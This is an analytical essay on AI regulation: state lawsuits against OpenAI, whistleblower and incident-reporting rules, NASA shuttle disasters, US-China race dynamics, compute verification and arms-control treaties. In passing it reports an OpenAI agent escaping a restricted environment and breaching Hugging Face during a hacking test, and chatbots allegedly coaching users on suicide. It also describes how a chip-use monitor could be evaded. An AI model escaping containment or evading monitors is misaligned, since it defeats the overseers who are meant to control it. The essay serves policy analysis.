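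Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that same month. On 14 October eight more states each sued the company in their own courts. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that seven of the attorneys general are Republicans and one is a Democrat. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe for young people while the chatbot encouraged delusions, coached users on suicide and assisted violence. Arizona argues that commercial priorities took precedence over essential safety measures, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry.

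Some states have asked courts to regulate how OpenAI develops models. On 28 September, Florida asked a judge to stop the company from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards (Engadget, *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*). *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* (The Free Press Journal) reports that the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which researchers have not settled.

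A state court's power over a national company is also uncertain. Florida's consumer law provides for orders that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* expresses doubt that such an order could control model development elsewhere. OpenAI could perhaps comply by withdrawing a product from Florida.

The possible penalties are larger than those in SB 53. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. If a court treated misleading 100,000 users as 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Courts have wide discretion over the number of violations and the size of the penalty, so OpenAI would probably pay much less even if it lost.

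### Harm first, proof later

Lawsuits usually follow harm. When 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to demand better safeguards, they could already cite at least six deaths in which chatbots had allegedly played a part (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). Florida's suit arose partly from a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, 14 months before the state sued.

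Causation is hard to prove because a person makes the final decision. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the accused gunman only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage a crime (Faegre Drinker, 2026). If he could have found the same facts with a search engine, the shooting might have happened anyway. Prosecutors say he also used the chatbot as a confidant, a role a search engine could not have filled.

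Sometimes nobody can prove causation even when a product has done harm. Suppose a type of attack normally happens 10 times a year, and a new model raises the number to 15. The model caused five of the attacks, but each victim can show only a one in three chance that theirs was among them. Civil courts usually require a chance above one in two, so without other evidence all 15 victims would lose. On statistics alone, the model would have to more than double the number of attacks before any victim could win.

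The deception claims avoid much of this problem because a state can seek penalties for a misleading statement about safety without proving that the statement led to a particular death. But Florida's motion quotes warnings from OpenAI's own leaders as evidence of the danger, so lawyers may advise other developers to say less about the risks they see. A statutory duty to publish test results would make staying silent a less attractive way to avoid liability.

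### The night before Challenger

Employees can often see a danger long before anyone has grounds to sue. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers warned that the space shuttle Challenger might fail. It broke apart the next day, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later reconstructed how NASA came to launch the shuttle.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built. Hot gas had damaged rings on several flights. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on launches because of the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

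On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers discussed the launch with NASA by telephone. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued that cold rubber would seal the joints too slowly. The worst leak of gas past the seals had occurred on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol recommended not launching below that temperature.

Mulloy attacked the evidence, which was incomplete, and asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case. The senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided without the engineers to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign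 the recommendation, so a vice president in Utah signed it.

NASA wanted to reach 24 shuttle flights a year and had already postponed the Challenger launch several times. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe.

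The objection never reached the two senior officials responsible for the launch decision. Mulloy did not report it up the shuttle programme's chain of command because he thought the matter was settled at his level once Thiokol had changed its advice. The officials did not know about his six waivers either. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

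In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal because each shuttle with damaged seals had returned safely. She rejected the view that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, harsher penalties for breaking rules would have done little, since the managers believed they were following them. A rule that any engineer's objection must reach top managers would have worked whether or not she is right.

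McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission what had happened. Thiokol moved McDonald to a lesser job, then restored him after members of Congress threatened its contracts.

### A technical authority after Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. Foam had struck its wing during launch, and the damage let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere 16 days later. All seven astronauts died. Engineers had tried several times to get images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it to the managers.

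The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam strike had. Its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and the programme's managers were trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would set technical requirements and decide on all waivers from them. The authority would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

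Under such a system, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and an engineer's objection would have gone to someone whose career did not depend on launching that week.

NASA adopted a modified version, which left the final decision with the agency's head. In 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety formally opposed the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because of a remaining foam problem. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. They accepted that reasoning and did not appeal. The shuttle returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin judged the risk correctly. He knew about the objections and took responsibility for the decision, which nobody at the top had done in 1986.

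A frontier developer could give its safety team a budget that product managers cannot cut and sole power to approve exceptions to the company's framework. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance but does not require this arrangement.

### Protection for AI staff

SB 53 addresses the failure to pass warnings upward. A large developer must let its safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on its response, and tell its directors and officers about the reports at least every three months. Anyone the company punishes for a protected report can sue. Once they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

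The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models might not qualify, nor would a contractor who tests them. California's older whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of the law, but a company can develop a dangerous model without breaking the law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would also cover contractors and former staff. The June 2026 federal discussion draft also contained protections for AI employees, according to Broadband Breakfast.

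| | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A developer's safety staff | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | AI security flaws, AI-related breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a serious danger |
| Existing defence contractor law | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Breaches of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement, or a serious danger to public health or safety |

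Whistleblowers are hardest to protect when their work is classified. An engineer who discovered that a military model was easy to steal could commit a crime by telling a journalist, or a California official without a security clearance. The defence contractor law would protect the engineer for reporting it to the Pentagon's inspector general, but the law excludes most work for intelligence agencies, whose contractors have separate and weaker protections. Inspectors general are themselves vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

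Incident reporting should reduce the need for whistleblowers, but SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows that catastrophic risk is materially greater. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 may not qualify, because it caused no reported injuries and the agent escaped by exploiting a software flaw during a hacking test.

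OpenAI could not have reported the breach promptly because it did not know about it. Fifteen attorneys general wrote in a letter of 3 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), that OpenAI had identified its agent as responsible only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who reported wrongdoing and stop such tests until it could run them safely. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to do so. Federal legislators should copy that provision and cover serious escapes that cause no injury, since reports of these would give officials a chance to act early.

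### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving AI. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views and that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

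Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. Whistleblower laws are poorly suited to such a warning, because he was not reporting a violation and probably did not count as safety staff under SB 53. An attorney general who received the warning would have had nothing specific to investigate.

Anthropic has said it is taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment stress-testing team, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as adding that Anthropic "is trying its best" and that the risk from current models is low.

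David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier releases and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. On 3 October he published an essay explaining why he had quit. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* summarises his argument that releasing systems and then fixing their problems makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted developers to adopt the slow, careful planning used for nuclear power plants, and he thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the companies.

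OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). It had some evidence for this. By 25 September it had paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a restricted environment. Three days later it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests. So internal warnings can work at OpenAI, at least when test results support them and managers agree. But within days, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. That may be true, but the dismissals could still discourage other employees from speaking up.

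The resignations reached people with some power. Florida quoted Coxon in its September motion, and Democrats have signalled that in the new Congress they will examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, as Lau and colleagues report. A warning can therefore give evidence and public support to someone who already wants to act. But the resignations did not oblige OpenAI, Anthropic or any regulator to change a plan, and both companies lost an employee who was willing to object.

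Under existing American law, federal employees can report certain dangers to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate federal agency. If the office finds a substantial likelihood that a disclosure is right, the head of the employee's agency must investigate and normally report back within 60 days. The office then sends the report to the president and Congress with the whistleblower's comments. An AI law could give developers' staff the same right to have their warnings investigated, but by the regulator instead of the company. The regulator might still reject a warning, but it would have to give reasons that Congress could question.

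## Whether states can bind one another

A whistleblower's warning can prompt a regulator to act against developers in its own country, but not against those in a rival country. A government therefore faces much the same choice as each of the two companies deciding whether to run a safety test, except that no higher authority can fine a government for skipping it.

### The rival-state argument

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump called the idea "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins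 AI wins". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked about a pause, said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

The argument is that strict safety rules slow a country's AI developers, that its rival will not adopt similar rules, that nobody could check whether it had, and that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage. The argument fails if the rules slow developers only a little or if a lead is not decisive. But only one of the two claims about the rival has to be true, because a promise that nobody can check gives little more assurance than a refusal.

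### How much speed safety costs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader spends half its computing power on making models more capable and 5% on making them safer. In the model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power. If a law made the leader double its safety share at the expense of capability research, then on Gan's assumptions capability research would slow by about 5%, adding less than three weeks to an 18-month period of development. Safety research would go about 21% faster.

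Many real rules would slow developers down even less. Publishing a framework takes staff time but almost no computing power. The 60-day review in the American AI Security Act would delay a model's release, but the developer could train its successor in the meantime. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, yet *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that they are only about seven months behind American developers. Their shortage of advanced chips probably explains more of that gap than the assessments do.

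Some safety rules could even lengthen a lead. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. A rule that made developers guard their research better would therefore slow the follower more than the leader.

A ban on training more capable models until researchers can prove them safe would be very different, because it could last for years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but accept that building advanced AI is faster without regard for safety. Gan also found that a monthly limit on risk could backfire if the follower kept racing. The limit would slow the leader mostly near the end, so the follower could catch up just as both had their most dangerous models. The premise is therefore a weak argument against tests, reports and security rules, but a strong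 one against a long pause by one country alone.

### Whether China would reciprocate

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see little sign of it in what China says or does publicly, and point out that American technology companies have done much to spread the idea of a race. But a secret programme would leave few public signs. China's 2023 rules are also poor evidence of restraint, because they largely serve to control political content and do not cover models that a developer keeps to itself.

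In September 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. ("SI", short for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He argued that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has a point, since a pause suits the country that is behind and Xi might be less keen on restraint if China were leading, but on the public record the American government is the one refusing to slow down.

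Each country's reluctance may depend on the other's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that legislators in both countries seem to have retreated from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind. If so, the expectation that the other country won't restrain itself is partly self-fulfilling, and an agreement that both sides could verify might make each more willing to accept stricter rules.

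So far the United States and China have given up very little in their promises to each other. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this as a rule against launching any "major military operation" without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

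The promise does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise, like the bills in Congress that require a human decision, would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

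### What inspectors could detect

Baker and colleagues say inspectors must verify that a country uses its declared AI chips as it claims and has no large undeclared stock of them. Governments could soon start using whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying to help with both checks. The success of these methods would depend on how many people knew about any cheating and how loyal they were. Security features in the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure electricity use could give firmer evidence, but a determined government could probably evade them unless much more research is done first.

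A recent experiment had encouraging results for monitoring declared chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learns how much current a chip draws during permitted work and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. The researchers tried five ways of disguising forbidden training. When they alternated it with permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, however, because a large training run would set off thousands at once.

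The monitor's worst weakness is that it has to learn from a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and fail to flag it afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be to go unnoticed by outsiders, measuring size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table adds the time each site would need for a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

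| Chips at the site | What would give it away | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Enormous power use and cooling equipment | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers that look out of place on a small building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Very little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling units | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost nothing, since it fits in a shipping container | 79 years |

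Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding it. That finding rests largely on one study, whose software detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner.

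The hardest sites to find are too slow for such a training run today. But if better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 100, a site with 1,000 chips could finish in a month. An agreement might therefore also have to limit research into better methods, which is much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models. Inspectors could interview researchers instead, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance the field. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

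Limits on how countries use finished models are also difficult to verify. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use. Operators can already record which data centre answered a request, but a tamper-proof certificate showing which hardware produced each answer still needs research. A stolen or copied model can also run on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it.

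Detecting a violation helps only if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing while both countries pause, so a follower that starts cheating two years in needs only 5.7 months. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

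Gan's figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is a serious problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's five-year pause. Negotiators could slow this process by limiting the production of new chips. Such a limit would be easier to verify than a limit on research, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Inspectors could therefore verify compliance for very large training runs, provided that governments let them in. Governments may refuse, because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may also learn military secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start with a smaller step, telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how their most capable models are progressing.

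### Whether a lead is decisive

A small lead could matter enormously if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. Within months, the leading country might be able to find its rival's nuclear submarines or build a working missile defence. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously but also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that even a superintelligent system would struggle against countermeasures. A rival might also steal the technology, and new weapons take time to build even if AI designs them quickly.

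Even if a lead were decisive, racing might not be the safer choice. A government that believed its rival was about to become unbeatable might attack first, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The winner would also gain little if it lost control of its own system.

A country with a large lead can also more easily accept the delays that safety rules cause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to race, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let it use some of that time to improve safety. The lead makes AI safer only if the government uses some of it this way. Two months of extra testing would leave ten months if the lead is a year, as Trump says, or five if it is seven months.

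The rival-state argument therefore weighs against a long unilateral halt to frontier development, but it is a poor reason to reject rules on testing, secure model storage or incident reporting. Those rules also protect a country from its own developers' mistakes, whatever its rival does.

### Four treaties under pressure

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped launch the treaty while secretly expanding its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the programme only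 in 1992. Governments later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose secrets.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, about 72,000 tonnes, the last of it in the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. But international investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the UN's investigation, and the treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Any member could also have demanded a short-notice inspection of any site in Syria, which Syria would have had no right to refuse, but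 as Scher points out, no member has ever used that power.

The 1997 landmine ban relies mainly on its members' own reports. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined between 2003 and 2012, when an attack from Russia seemed unlikely. They reconsidered their membership after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice", according to JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025). The Baltic states left that December, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026.

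Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls these withdrawals the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during an armed conflict. It announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, and the other members replied that the treaty did not permit that either.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, covers civilian power plants. It requires effective separation between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear power. Members report on their compliance every three years and question one another, but the convention provides for no inspections or penalties. Japan belonged to the convention from the start but kept its regulator inside its industry ministry until after the Fukushima disaster. The convention has also not stopped the White House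 from directing the American regulator.

| Treaty | Verification | Notice needed to leave | Military value of what members gave up | Outcome under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None | 3 months | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet eyes | Large secret programme |
| Chemical weapons | Inspections | 90 days | Low for most members, higher for Syria in its civil war | Declared stockpiles destroyed; Syria used chemical weapons |
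| Landmines | Members' own reports | 6 months, but not during a war | High for countries that fear an invasion | Five open withdrawals |
| Nuclear safety | Review by other members | 1 year | None | Japan ignored the separation rule for about 16 years |

Verification seems to explain part of the difference between the two weapons conventions. Inspectors could count chemical shells as workers destroyed them, whereas nobody could enter a Soviet laboratory. But the chemical treaty also began after the Cold War, when Russia had less money and less reason to cheat. Syria suggests that inspections do not stop a government that is determined to use a weapon and has a powerful ally to protect it.

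The military value of landmines is a good explanation for the five withdrawals from the landmine treaty, since all five countries border Russia. However, Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the treaty. Military value cannot explain Japan's conduct, because the nuclear safety convention did not require it to give up any weapons. Political inconvenience seems to have been enough to keep Japan from moving its regulator.

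Withdrawal terms explain less. The Soviet Union could have left the biological weapons treaty with three months' notice, but cheating was more attractive because other members remained bound. Poland and its neighbours left the landmine treaty openly, giving other states six months' warning.

Four treaties are too few to separate these explanations, especially because the countries also differed in their form of government and in whether they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The cases are still evidence that inspections don't guarantee compliance and that some states comply without them.

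AI may have more military value than anything these four treaties covered. The closest precedent is probably nuclear arms control. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted three decades, until the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and left in 2019. Rivals can therefore limit weapons they value highly, but AI models are harder to count than missiles.

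### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced negotiations on military AI concern autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as incendiary bombs. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN meeting. The group had agreed on what rules for "killer robots" might contain but not on whether they should be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text from the talks.

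The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the review conference held every five years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

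The conference ended with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on a binding treaty.

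In a paper published before the conference, the ICRC (2026) cited the same convention's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a hopeful precedent. The ban came before armies had begun to use the weapons widely. But armies gave up little by accepting it, because they had other ways to disable soldiers. Autonomous drones, by contrast, are already useful in war, particularly when the enemy jams the radio link to their operators.

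A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than the ban on lasers. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, which an army could change in minutes. Inspectors would need to see records of attacks, which armies rarely share. A ban on weapons that target people would face the same difficulty, since software that recognises a truck can often be retrained to recognise a soldier.

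Some observers and former officers think willing countries should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single member could block them. The countries behind the landmine ban did this in 1997 and got a strict treaty within about a year, but without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty still influenced the United States. Abramson reports that the country avoided using banned landmines for more than two decades, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, although it gave some to Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use the mines anywhere in the world. Because the United States had never joined the treaty, it did not have to give six months' notice of withdrawal.
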